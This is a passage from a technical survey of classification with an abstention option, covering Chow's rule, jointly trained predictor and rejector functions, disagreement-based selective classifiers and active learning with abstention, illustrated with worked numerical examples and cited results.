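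To put numbers on their example, suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Labels are coin flips below 2, always −1 from 2 to 6, and always 1 above 6. The best linear score is h(x) = x − 6. With an abstention penalty of 0.2, the best rule abstains below 2 and makes no errors, for a Chow risk of 0.04. But the score at x = 1 has absolute value 5, larger than at any input above 6. Raising the threshold from 0 makes the classifier abstain first on clean inputs around the boundary, and it reaches the noisy inputs only after abstaining on everything from 2 to 10. The best threshold is 0, so the classifier never abstains and its Chow risk is 0.10. Moving the boundary doesn't help. A second linear function, s(x) = x − 2, solves the problem if the classifier abstains wherever s is negative.

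Training the two functions together can also matter. Suppose labels are now 1 below 3.5, −1 from 3.5 to 6.5, and 1 above that. No linear score classifies all three intervals correctly. The one with the fewest errors predicts 1 everywhere and is wrong on 30% of inputs. A linear abstention function added afterwards can remove those errors only by also abstaining on every input to one side of them, for a Chow risk of 0.13. A learner that chooses both functions at once would put the classification boundary at 6.5 and abstain below 3.5, for a Chow risk of 0.07. Its classifier makes more errors on its own, but abstention can remove them all.

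A classifier with two boundaries would make no errors here and would never need to abstain. Similarly, *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) argues that special losses for abstention are necessary only when the hypothesis class is too limited to include the Bayes classifier. That is right about training the classifier, but it does not mean we can use the classifier's score to decide when to abstain. In the first example, the linear score already gives the best possible answers, yet abstaining based on a threshold on that score still fails.

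The loss L also jumps, so Cortes and colleagues replace it with a convex surrogate:

max( 1 + (s(x) − y·h(x))/2, c·(1 − s(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0 ).

The first part penalizes a wrong score unless s(x) is low enough, and the second penalizes a low s(x). At c = 0.25, the ideal outputs give a loss of 0 for a right answer, 2.5 for a wrong one and 0.625 for an abstention. These are the original losses of 0, 1 and 0.25 multiplied by 2.5, and the surrogate is calibrated. The extra freedom increases the risk of overfitting, since the bound on the gap between training and true Chow risk includes a capacity term for each of the two function classes.

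Cortes and colleagues compared this method with a threshold on a score trained with Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss, on seven small public data sets. At c = 0.25, the separate function had the lower average loss on six of them, and the difference was statistically significant on five. The largest gain was on a skin-colour data set, where the loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043 even though the method abstained on 5% of inputs instead of 9%. On a liver data set it did slightly worse than the threshold, with a loss of 0.248. It abstained on 98% of those inputs, and abstaining on all of them would have given a loss of 0.25. The separate function also has its own adjustable parameters, so some of the gains may come from flexibility in general.

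### More classes and limited function classes

Extending this method to more than two classes proved difficult, and for some years it was an open question whether any calibrated surrogate existed for a classifier with a separate abstention function. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) answered it by constructing several families of such surrogates in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*.

Their guarantees also address a weakness of calibration, which compares a learned rule with the best of all possible functions. A learner searches a limited class of functions, where minimizing a calibrated loss can produce a poor rule. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes an example by Long and Servedio in which a linear classifier could separate the labels perfectly. Minimizing a calibrated loss over linear functions still left errors, while minimizing a loss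 that was not calibrated removed them. Mao and colleagues instead bound how far the learned pair is from the best pair in the function classes the learner uses. The bound depends on how close the surrogate risk is to its minimum over those classes, with a correction that vanishes when the classes contain every function. They also prove that some of their losses are calibrated and avoid the failure in Long and Servedio's example, which settled a second open question.

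A popular alternative treats abstention as an extra class, and the model abstains when that class has the highest score. Mao and colleagues show that this can require more complicated functions than using a separate classifier and abstention function. In their example, inputs are spread evenly over a disc. One straight line cuts off a region where both labels are equally likely, and another separates the two classes in the rest. A linear classifier and a linear abstention function reproduce the best rule exactly. With an extra class and linear scores, the model abstains where the abstention score is at least as large as the absolute value of the first class's score. That region is generally a wedge between two lines, so it cannot match the region behind a single line.

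Mao and colleagues also analyse two-stage training, which fits the classifier with a standard loss, freezes it and then learns only the abstention function. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) extends the approach to systems that pass an input to one of several experts. Two-stage training suits large models that are too expensive to retrain. On three standard small-image datasets, it consistently beat methods that add an extra class for abstention, while training both functions at once only matched those methods. This fits the argument about limited hypothesis classes, because neural networks are flexible enough that ignoring abstention in the first stage may do little harm.

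### When data is scarce

All these methods are designed to approximate Chow's rule, so given enough data they abstain where labels are noisy. With little data, it may also be useful to identify inputs where more data could change the prediction. Franc and Paplham's predictor abstains on these inputs, where its regret, the expected gap in loss between it and the Bayes classifier, exceeds a threshold δ.

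The learner can't observe this gap, because it doesn't know the Bayes classifier. Franc and Paplham therefore use Bayesian learning, which gives every candidate model θ a probability in the light of the training data D. For ordinary classification errors, the expected regret is

E(x, D) = average over θ of max_y p(y | x, θ) − max_y p(y | x, D),

where p(y | x, D) is the label probability averaged over all the models. The first part is the expected accuracy of someone who knew the right model, and the second is the accuracy the learner expects of its own answer.

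Suppose two models are equally plausible, and compare three inputs:

| η(x) under model 1 | η(x) under model 2 | Average η(x) | Chance of error | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

A plug-in rule using the averaged probability treats the first two inputs alike. The epistemic predictor abstains only on the first (for any δ below 0.4), where knowing which model is right would determine which label to predict. It answers on the second because both models give each label a probability of 0.5. On the third, the models disagree about η(x), but both favour label 1, so it answers because knowing which model is right would not change the prediction.

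The chance of error is the sum of the expected regret and the error that would remain if the learner knew the right model. Franc and Paplham prove that thresholding the regret is optimal when the goal is to minimize excess loss relative to the Bayes classifier, with a fixed penalty for each abstention. If every wrong answer carries a penalty, it is better to threshold the total chance of error, because the epistemic predictor, which thresholds only the regret, answers low-regret inputs even when their labels are as random as a coin flip. The epistemic predictor is better suited to identifying inputs for which more training data would be worth collecting.

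Franc and Paplham tested the idea on data simulated by adding noise of known size to random cubic curves. They averaged over 3,000 trials for each training set size and measured the regret on accepted inputs across all levels of coverage. The epistemic predictor had the lowest regret at every training set size. With few examples, a predictor that thresholded the total expected loss did almost as well, because lack of data caused most of the uncertainty. As the training set grew, that predictor increasingly abstained because of noise, and its regret became higher relative to the epistemic predictor's.

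The test favoured the method because it measured regret, which the method minimizes, and because the learner was given the form of the curves and the noise. For neural networks, averaging over all plausible models is intractable, and Franc and Paplham leave the necessary approximations to future work. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) derives a similar rule for a model that is already trained. If the loss counts only the model's excess loss over predicting the true label probabilities, the best rule abstains where the model's probabilities diverge most from the true ones. Applying this rule requires estimating the true probabilities, which is hardest where data is scarce.

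## Abstaining where the classifiers that fit the data disagree

The consistent selective strategy of El-Yaniv and Wiener needs only the version space, which is the set of classifiers that fit the training sample. It does not need a probability for every candidate model, as Franc and Paplham's predictor does. It answers an input if all the classifiers in the version space give the same label, and abstains otherwise. The inputs on which it abstains form the region of disagreement.

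The strategy assumes that labels contain no noise and that the true rule, f\*, belongs to F. Then f\* fits the training sample, so it is in the version space. When every classifier in the version space gives a point the same label, f\* gives that label too, so the label is correct. The selective risk is therefore zero for every training sample, not just with high probability.

No other strategy with this guarantee has higher coverage. Suppose another strategy answers 1 at an input x where classifiers in the version space disagree. Some classifier h in the version space labels x as 0, and the same sample could have arisen if h were the true rule. The strategy would then be wrong at x, so it must abstain there to rule out errors for every distribution and every true rule in F. A learner that accepts a small chance of error, or knows something about the distribution, can answer more often.

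### A threshold on a line

Let inputs be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let F contain every rule that outputs 1 at or above some threshold and 0 below it. If the largest training input with label 0 is 0.612 and the smallest with label 1 is 0.631, any threshold between those two values fits the sample. The strategy abstains on inputs between 0.612 and 0.631 and answers on all others.

With m examples, the chance that none falls within a distance s above the true threshold is (1 − s)^m. The distance to the nearest example above therefore averages 1/(m + 1), provided that the threshold is not close to either end of the line. The same holds below, so the region of disagreement covers 2/(m + 1) of the inputs on average, or 2% with 99 examples. In about one sample in twenty it covers more than 4.7%. (The 99 examples cut the line into 100 gaps that average 1%, but the true threshold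 is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one.)

An ordinary classifier with its threshold in the middle of the gap would answer every input and get about 0.5% of them wrong. Abstaining on 2% of inputs removes these errors, but the ordinary classifier would have answered about three in four of those inputs correctly.

### Deciding one input at a time

The version space usually contains infinitely many classifiers, so the learner can't list them. El-Yaniv and Wiener instead run two tests when an input x arrives. They add x to the training sample with label 1 and check whether some classifier in F fits the enlarged sample, then repeat the test with label 0 instead. If both tests succeed, two classifiers in the version space disagree on x, so the strategy abstains. If only one succeeds, the strategy predicts the label used in that test.

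For linear classifiers, each test checks whether a hyperplane can separate two sets of points, and standard methods can determine this efficiently. If neither label works, no hyperplane separates the training data alone, so one of the strategy's assumptions is false.

The same tests can improve any other abstention rule in the noise-free case. The system can answer wherever the rule would abstain but all classifiers in the version space agree, which raises coverage without adding errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener report that this improved the risk-coverage curve of linear classifiers that abstain near the boundary.

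### How coverage depends on the hypothesis class

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the abstention rate is at most

(|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where |F| is the number of classifiers. To see why, take any group of classifiers whose members disagree somewhere on at least a share ε of inputs. The whole group can stay in the version space only if no training example falls where its members disagree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). There are at most 2^|F| groups, so the chance that any such group survives is at most 2^|F| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

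An ordinary classifier that fits the sample has a corresponding bound on its error rate, with ln |F| in place of |F| ln 2, because the proof only has to rule out bad classifiers one by one. With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error bound is 0.1%, while the abstention bound is 7%.

This dependence on |F| is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose there are n rare inputs and one common one, and each of n classifiers answers 1 on a different rare input and 0 everywhere else. Until the rare input with label 1 turns up in training, any rare input not yet seen might be the one, so the strategy must abstain on all of them. An ordinary learner could answer 0 everywhere and be wrong on a single input. For this class, El-Yaniv and Wiener choose a distribution on which, with probability at least δ, the abstention rate is at least

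(|F| − (16/3) ln(1/(1 − 2δ))) / (8m),

for δ up to 1/4 and as long as the expression is below 1. With the numbers above, that is about 1.2%. The two bounds differ by a factor of about 5.5, however large the class.

For infinite classes, no guarantee of this kind holds in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener distribute inputs uniformly over two short circular arcs in a plane, which bulge towards each other, and label them by a straight line that passes between the arcs. For any new input on the right-hand arc, a line just inside the tangent there separates it from every training input on the same arc, because the arc bulges to the left. The arcs are short enough that the whole left-hand arc lies on the same side of this line as the new input. The line therefore fits the data but gives the new input the wrong label, so the strategy abstains. The same happens at every new input, however large the sample,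 so coverage is zero.

Ordinary learning is easy here, since a standard bound with V = 3 shows that, with probability 95%, any line that fits 10,000 examples errs on at most 0.7% of new inputs. The strategy still abstains on every input because the examples don't determine where those few errors are.

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define the star number of F as the largest number of inputs for which F contains a base classifier and, for each input, another classifier that differs from the base on that input and agrees with it on the others. The star number is 2 for thresholds but infinite for the two bad cases, lines in a plane and intervals on a line. An interval classifier outputs 1 inside an interval and 0 outside, so if all labels in the sample are 0, a tiny interval around any unseen input still fits the sample.

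| Class and true rule | V | Average abstention with 99 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, threshold at 0.5 | 1 | 2% |
| Intervals, interval from 0.3 to 0.6 | 2 | 4% |
| Intervals, all labels 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Lines, two arcs | 3 | 100% |

When the star number is infinite, no guarantee can hold for every distribution and true rule, but particular cases can still be easy, as the second row shows.

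### Guarantees for favourable distributions

The important quantity in a given case is n̂, the size of the smallest subset of the training examples that gives the same version space as the whole sample. For thresholds, only the examples on either side of the gap are needed, so n̂ is at most 2. On the two arcs, every example is needed, so n̂ = m.

Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the abstention rate is at most

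(10 n̂ ln(em/n̂) + 4 ln(2/δ)) / m.

The classifiers in the version space agree on every training example, so no training example lies in the region of disagreement. If a few examples determine this region, it is unlikely to be large, because all the others fall outside it. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) removes the logarithm of m and obtains a bound proportional to (n̂ + ln(1/δ))/m.

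These bounds describe the rate well but not the actual amount. For thresholds with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the 2014 bound is 2.1%, while the average region covers 0.02%.

For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener bound n̂ when the inputs are drawn from a fixed number of Gaussian distributions. An example can matter only if it is a corner of the convex hull of its class, the smallest convex shape containing every example with that label. Most points drawn from a Gaussian lie well inside the hull. With d features, n̂ is at most of order (ln m)^(d−1)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, so the abstention rate falls almost as fast as 1/m. This is encouraging with two or three features, but with ten features and a million examples, (ln m)^9 is about 18 billion, so the bound is uninformative unless its constant is tiny.

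### Between no errors and full coverage

A designer who prefers a few errors to many abstentions can use El-Yaniv and Wiener's controllable version, which answers each input in the region of disagreement with probability α. It makes no errors at α = 0 and is an ordinary classifier at α = 1. In the threshold example, α = 1/2 gives 99% coverage on average and wrong answers on about 0.25% of inputs.

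Choosing at random which inputs in the gap to answer causes more errors than necessary, because errors are more likely in the middle of the gap than at its edges. If the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a gap containing 2% of inputs, abstaining on the middle half of the gap gives the same 99% coverage, with wrong answers on an average of 0.125% of inputs.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove a limit for all selective classifiers. There is a distribution on which any classifier that abstains on less than about V/(16m) of inputs has, with probability at least δ, a selective risk of at least about V/(16m). With V = 100 and 1,000 examples, abstaining on fewer than 0.6% of inputs can't guarantee a selective risk below 0.6%.

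### Matching the best classifier when labels are noisy

When labels are noisy, F may contain no classifier that fits the sample, and one that does fit may be wrong. Error-free answers are therefore not possible in general. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2011) aim only to do at least as well on the accepted inputs as f\*, the classifier in F with the lowest true error rate R(f\*). In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) state the goal input by input. They call a selective classifier pointwise-competitive if it gives the same answer as f\* on every input it accepts.

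Their strategy replaces the version space with a larger set. The learner finds the classifier f̂ with the fewest training errors and keeps every classifier whose training error rate is at most 2σ higher. It answers where all of these agree. The allowance is

σ = 2 √( (2V ln(2em/V) + ln(8/δ)) / m ).

With high probability, the training error of f\* is at most σ above its true error, and the true error of f̂ is at most σ above its training error. Since f\* has the lowest true error, its training error is at most 2σ above that of f̂, so the set contains f\*. When all the classifiers in the set agree on an answer, it is then also f\*'s answer. A large majority would not be enough, because f\* may disagree with every other classifier in the set at some input.

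Unanimity is hard to reach because the set of classifiers is large. For lines in a plane, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, 2σ is 0.32, so the learner must keep every line whose training error rate is within 32 percentage points of the lowest. With a million examples, this margin falls to 3.8 points.

An answer that agrees with f\* can still be wrong. In the earlier example, inputs run from 0 to 10 and labels are nearly random from 8 upwards. If F contains all thresholds, f\* has its threshold at 5. With enough data, the strategy abstains only in a narrow band around 5 and answers 1 above 8, as f\* does. Its selective risk stays close to the error rate at full coverage because, unlike Chow's rule, it answers on the noisy inputs. If F contains no good classifier, the strategy also repeats the errors that f\* makes because of the limits of F. Enlarging F to reduce those errors adds classifiers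 that can disagree.

### The disagreement coefficient

How often the noisy-label strategy abstains depends on whether classifiers that are almost the same as f\* differ from it in the same place or in many different places. Let B(f\*, r) be the set of classifiers in F that differ from f\* on at most a share r of inputs, and let Δ(r) be the share of inputs on which at least two classifiers in this set disagree. The disagreement coefficient is the largest ratio of the two shares:

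θ(r₀) = sup over r > r₀ of Δ(r)/r.

For thresholds with uniform inputs, the classifiers in B(f\*, r) have thresholds up to r on either side of the best one. They disagree on a band of width 2r, so θ = 2. For intervals when f\* always outputs 0, the intervals of length r together cover the whole line, so Δ(r) = 1 for every r, and θ(r₀) = 1/r₀ grows without limit as r₀ shrinks. For linear classifiers through the origin, with inputs uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, Wiener and colleagues cite a result that θ(r₀) is within a factor of 4 of π√d when r₀ is small.

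Wiener and El-Yaniv also need a condition on the noise. It requires that a classifier whose error rate exceeds that of f\* by e differ from f\* on at most a fraction B·e^β of inputs, for constants B ≥ 1 and β between 0 and 1. If F contains the Bayes classifier, the condition holds under Massart noise with bound ν, with β = 1 and B = 1/(1 − 2ν), because each input on which a classifier differs from the Bayes classifier adds at least 1 − 2ν to the expected error. Under the Tsybakov noise condition, β = α/(1 + α), where α is now the noise exponent.

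All the classifiers that the learner keeps have, with high probability, a true error rate within 4σ of f\*'s. By the noise condition they differ from f\* on at most B·(4σ)^β of inputs each, and θ converts this into a bound on where any of them disagree:

abstention rate ≤ θ · B · (4σ)^β.

The bound for thresholds is 12% with ν = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a million examples. Without noise, a million examples leave an average region of 0.0002%. Part of the difference comes from loose constants, but even with β = 1 the bound shrinks only as 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/m.

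Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, drop the noise condition and use a smaller allowance when the best classifier makes few errors. Their abstention rate is at most θ(R₀)·R₀, where

R₀ = 2R(f\*) + 11A/m + 6√(A·R(f\*)/m) and A = 4V ln(16em/(Vδ)).

If R(f\*) is zero, the bound falls as 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. Otherwise it levels off near 2θ·R(f\*). For threshold classifiers with R(f\*) = 1%, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 5.3%, and more data can't bring it below 4%.

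Some abstention can be unavoidable even with unlimited data. In Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's example, inputs are uniform on [0, 1], every label is 0, and F has only two classifiers. One predicts 1 on the lowest 5% of inputs, the other predicts 1 on the highest 5%, and both predict 0 elsewhere, so they tie for best with a 5% error rate. Any strategy that must agree with both whenever it makes a prediction has to abstain on the 10% of inputs where they disagree, although the labels there are perfectly predictable.

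Gelbhart and El-Yaniv also prove a converse. If some pointwise-competitive strategy has an abstention rate that falls like 1/m, up to logarithmic factors, then θ(r) grows at most like a power of ln(1/r). So when θ(r) grows faster than that, no pointwise-competitive strategy can achieve this rate.

### Comparison with distance from the boundary

As in the noise-free case, the learner can decide whether to abstain on an input x without listing the classifiers in the set. It finds the classifier with the fewest training errors among those that give x the opposite label to f̂. Wiener and El-Yaniv call the amount by which its training error rate exceeds that of f̂ the disbelief index. If the index is at most 2σ, this classifier belongs to the set and disagrees with f̂, so the strategy abstains. If the index is larger, every classifier that gives x the opposite label is outside the set, so the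 strategy answers.

Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on noisy data is computationally hard in general, and when the classifier must also give an input x a particular label, even a good approximation can be infeasible to compute. Wiener and El-Yaniv therefore approximated the search with support vector machines (SVMs), setting a very high penalty on training errors. To force a label on x, they added x to the training data with that label and ten times the weight of all the other examples together. Because the index varies a lot from sample to sample, they calculated it on 11 random resamples of the training data and took the median. Many inputs had the same index, so they broke ties by distance from the decision boundary.

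They then abandoned the threshold 2σ and used the index only as a confidence score, abstaining first on the inputs with the lowest values, so the method no longer guarantees agreement with f\*. The index is high in regions with many training examples, because forcing the wrong label there causes many training errors, whereas distance from the boundary keeps growing even where there are no examples.

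Both papers report a test on six medical data sets with linear SVMs. In each of 500 runs, the researchers randomly drew 100 training examples and 200 test examples (29 for the hepatitis set). They trained one SVM on the full training sample and ranked its answers both by the disbelief index and by distance from the boundary. The two methods therefore have the same error rate at full coverage and differ only in the order of abstention.

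The disbelief index gave a significantly better risk-coverage curve on five of the six data sets, and the methods did not differ significantly on the sixth, hepatitis. On the Pima diabetes data, ranking by distance never brought the error rate below 8%, however often the classifier abstained, while ranking by the index brought it steadily down to zero. On the Haberman data, which record survival after breast cancer surgery, the index reached error rates at coverages below 80% that distance did not reach at any coverage. In the 2015 paper, Wiener and El-Yaniv repeated the comparison with a kernel that allows curved boundaries, and the index did significantly better on all six sets.

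The 500 runs reuse the same few patients, so the error bars show the effect of random splits better than the uncertainty about new patients. Training sets of 100 examples also favour a score that measures lack of data, and the experiments do not show whether its advantage would last with thousands. With one forced fit per resample, scoring 200 test inputs takes 2,200 extra SVM fits, whereas distance from the boundary requires none.

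## How an option to abstain reduces the labels needed

A pointwise-competitive strategy may have to abstain often, because it must agree with f\*, the best classifier in F, on every input it accepts. A learner that only has to keep its Chow risk close to the error rate of f\* may disagree with f\* on some accepted inputs, and the option to abstain can then greatly reduce the number of labels it needs.

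Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, show this with a single input. The probability η that its label is 1 is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and F contains one classifier that answers 1 and one that answers 0. The better one has an error rate of 1/2 − ε and the other 1/2 + ε, so the wrong choice adds 2ε to the error rate. After m labels, the share of 1s typically differs from η by about 1/(2√m). To find the better classifier, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, or 10,000 if ε = 0.01.

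Now let the learner abstain at a loss of 1/2 − p, slightly less than the expected loss of a coin flip. Abstaining requires no labels, and its loss exceeds the better classifier's by (1/2 − p) − (1/2 − ε) = ε − p. This difference is below ε for every positive p, and it is negative when p exceeds ε.

If η could have any value, abstaining without first estimating it would be a mistake, since at η = 0.9 abstaining has a loss of almost 0.5 and the right answer has an expected loss of 0.1. In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, Zhu and Nowak (2022) collect labels until their confidence interval for η is no wider than p. If the interval excludes 1/2, it identifies the more probable label. If it contains 1/2, then η is between 1/2 − p and 1/2 + p, where abstaining has no greater expected loss than the best answer. With p = 0.01, a standard bound shows that about 74,000 labels are enough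 for 95% confidence, however small ε is.

### Fast learning without a noise assumption

An ordinary learner receives random labelled examples. Without any assumption about noise, it needs on the order of 1/ε² of them to bring its error rate within ε of f\*'s. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, prove that abstention at price 1/2 − p improves this. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner's Chow risk exceeds the error rate of f\* by at most a constant times

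(V ln(m/V) + ln(1/δ)) / (mp).

Leaving out constants and V, a learner that can abstain needs about (1/(pε))·ln(1/ε) examples. With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 9 million, compared with 100 million without abstention. Abstention saves examples only when ε is well below p. By these formulas, with p = 0.01, there is no saving once ε reaches about 0.0015.

The omitted constants are large. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy give explicit constants for a later version of the algorithm, and with V = 1 and δ = 0.05 their bound is about 51 billion examples at these values of p and ε. The formulas therefore describe how the number of examples grows as ε shrinks, but they don't indicate how many a practical learner should collect.

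The theorem also holds when F does not contain the Bayes classifier. In that case, learning can be slow even without noise, as Kääriäinen showed in 2006. Suppose a complicated rule determines every label, and slightly more than half of the inputs have label 1. If F contains only "always 0" and "always 1", the learner has to find out which label is more common, which is as hard as detecting a slightly biased coin. If each abstention counts as 0.49 of an error, the learner can avoid this problem by abstaining on every input, although a richer class might have predicted every label correctly.

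### The mid-point algorithm

Learning is slow when two classifiers have almost the same error rate but disagree on many inputs. Suppose f and g disagree on 10% of inputs and have error rates of 20.00% and 20.03%. In a sample of a million examples, they disagree on about 100,000, and chance shifts the difference between their error counts by about 316, or 0.03% of the sample. This is about as large as the true difference in their error rates, so the sample is too small to show reliably which is better.

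Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy combine such a pair into a mid-point classifier, which gives the common answer where f and g agree and abstains where they differ. With two classes, exactly one of them is wrong wherever they differ, so their average loss there is 1/2, and abstaining costs p less. Writing R for the error rate, the Chow risk of the mid-point is

(R(f) + R(g))/2 − p · P(f(X) ≠ g(X)).

In the example with p = 0.01, this is 20.015% − 0.1% = 19.915%, which is lower than either classifier's error rate. The learner therefore benefits from abstaining without having to determine which classifier is better.

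Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's version of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the classifier ĝ with the fewest training errors.
2. Keep every classifier f in F whose training error rate is at most 2s² + 2s√d higher, where d is the share of training examples on which f and ĝ differ.
3. Form the mid-point of ĝ with each classifier kept.
4. Return the mid-point with the lowest Chow risk on the training data.

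Here s² = (4/m)(3V ln(2em/V) + ln(56/δ)), so s shrinks roughly like 1/√m. The allowance in the second step depends on d because two classifiers that rarely differ can't have very different error rates. The classifiers kept include ĝ, and the mid-point of ĝ with itself never abstains, so the algorithm can choose to answer on every input. The 2019 version uses half of the sample for the first three steps and the other half for the last.

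Let u be the largest share of training examples on which any two of the classifiers kept disagree. With high probability, f\* is among those classifiers, and the excess of the returned classifier's Chow risk over R(f\*) is at most

8s² + 12s√u − (p/4)u.

The middle term arises because classifiers that disagree often are harder to compare. The last term is the gain from abstaining, which grows faster with u than the middle term does. At the worst value of u, the bound is about 144s²/p, which falls like 1/m up to a logarithmic factor. When √u is at least 49s/p, the bound is negative, so the learner has a lower Chow risk than f\*.

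The mid-point algorithm abstains only where two classifiers differ, whereas the unanimous strategy of El-Yaniv and Wiener abstains wherever any of the remaining classifiers disagree. For intervals on a line with every label 0, the unanimous strategy always abstains, while the mid-point algorithm abstains at most on the few gaps between examples where the two intervals it chooses differ. But unlike the unanimous strategy, it does not guarantee that each answer matches f\*. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy argue that this guarantee is not always desirable, since f\* may itself give the less probable label.

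### Choosing which labels to request

In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs from a large unlabelled pool to have labelled. This is useful when inputs are easy to collect but labelling them takes a lot of work. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million images that took 48,940 people more than two years to label.

When labels are noise-free and the classifier is a threshold on a line, the learner can use binary search. It requests the label of the middle input, discards the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeats. This takes about 14 labels to locate the threshold to within 0.01% of inputs, compared with about 10,000 labels for random examples. For an error of ε, the number of labels grows like ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, which researchers call an exponential saving.

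Noise can destroy this saving. In the one-input example there is nothing to choose between, so an active learner that must answer still needs on the order of 1/ε² labels. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove that abstention restores the saving in many cases. For any distribution, their active learner has a Chow risk within ε of R(f\*), with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of label requests of at most a constant times

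(V · θ(ε/p) / p²) · ln²(V/(pεδ)),

where θ is the disagreement coefficient, which measures how widely the disagreements of similar classifiers are spread.

The learner works in rounds, each with twice as many unlabelled inputs as the last. It requests labels only where the remaining classifiers disagree, then discards classifiers that make clearly more errors than the best one. If two of the remaining classifiers still disagree on a large enough share of inputs, with √u above 49s/p, a mid-point beats f\*, so the learner returns it and stops. Otherwise, the remaining classifiers are all similar, so if θ is small, they disagree only in a small region and the next round needs few labels.

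The saving is exponential when p is fixed and θ stays bounded as ε shrinks. θ stays bounded for thresholds, and for linear classifiers through the origin with inputs uniform on a sphere. The table compares the formulas for p = 0.01, leaving out constants as well as V, θ and δ.

| Target ε | Must always answer | May abstain, random examples | May abstain, chooses labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 46,000 | 850,000 |
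| 0.0001 | 100 million | 9 million | 1.9 million |
| 0.000001 | 1 trillion | 1.4 billion | 3.4 million |

When θ(r) grows like 1/r, as it can for intervals, the bound becomes about V/(pε) times a squared logarithm. The learner then gains nothing from choosing which points to label, although abstention still improves on 1/ε². But a large θ does not prove that active learning will fail. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, note that methods analysed through θ are inefficient on some problems. For learners that always answer, they give an algorithm that needs at most about ln |F| times as many labels as the best possible one, up to constant factors in the labels and the error.

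The bound has a leading factor of 1/p², so halving p quadruples that factor. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that a smaller power of 1/p is impossible in general because it would contradict known limits on active learning under Massart noise.

### Proper abstention

The mid-point algorithm has to find the classifier with the fewest errors, which is computationally hard even for linear classifiers. Zhu and Nowak avoid this search by using least squares to fit functions that estimate η. They assume that the true η belongs to the class of functions they fit.

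After each round, their learner keeps all functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one. For a new input x, the lowest and highest values of these functions give an interval that contains η(x) with high probability. The learner then follows three rules, shown here for p = 0.1:

- If the interval lies within 1/2 ± p, such as 0.45 to 0.58, it abstains and requests no label.
- If the interval excludes 1/2, such as 0.55 to 0.90, it gives the more probable label and requests no label.
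- Otherwise, as with 0.45 to 0.70, it requests the label.

The algorithm never requests a label when the interval is narrower than p, so its requests become rare as the intervals shrink. If some intervals are still undecided at the end, it uses the best-fitting function's answer.

The number of labels again grows with 1/p² and a power of ln(1/ε), but with a different disagreement coefficient, defined for functions that estimate η. For linear functions of D features, this coefficient is at most D for every distribution of inputs. If the class is convex, the learner needs on the order of 1/(pε) least-squares fits, ignoring logarithms and the size of the class, or about a million for p = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001. For other classes it needs on the order of 1/(p³ε), or 10 billion for the same values, so an algorithm described as "efficient" can still require a lot of computation. For finite classes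 that satisfy a further condition on their complexity, Zhu and Nowak also give an algorithm whose number of labels does not depend on ε, as in the one-input example.

Zhu and Nowak say a classifier has proper abstention if it abstains only where η(x) is between 1/2 − p and 1/2 + p, which is where Chow's rule abstains under the same penalty. Their learner has this property with high probability because it abstains only when its whole interval for η(x) lies in that range. It may still answer some inputs on which Chow's rule would abstain. The mid-point algorithm lacks the property because it can abstain where labels are certain but the two classifiers differ.

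Proper abstention depends on the assumption about η. Zhu and Nowak relax it to allow the best function an error of at most ε at every input. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy need no such condition. For neural networks, *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (2022) points out that requiring such a close approximation can make the number of labels grow like a power of 1/ε again. Its algorithm chooses the approximation level differently and keeps the exponential saving.

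Zhu and Nowak also show how a learner can waste its labels by querying every input whose label is uncertain. Let B be the number of labels it may request. In their example, a small easy region contains a share 1/(2B) of inputs. All of them have the same label, which is chosen once, as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Everywhere else, each label is a separate coin flip. On these noisy inputs η = 1/2, so any valid interval for η contains 1/2 and the learner keeps requesting labels. With probability about 61%, none of the first B inputs is in the easy region, and the learner uses all its labels on noisy inputs. It must then guess the easy region's label, which adds 1/(4B) to its expected error rate.

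Their abstaining learner stops requesting labels for the noisy inputs once the interval there lies within 1/2 ± p. It can then search more unlabelled inputs for easy ones. The damage in the example is small, at one error in 4 million inputs for a budget of a million labels. The querying learner can't reduce it within the budget, but the abstaining learner can reach much smaller error rates if the budget B is large enough compared with 1/p².

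### The benchmark and the cost of abstaining

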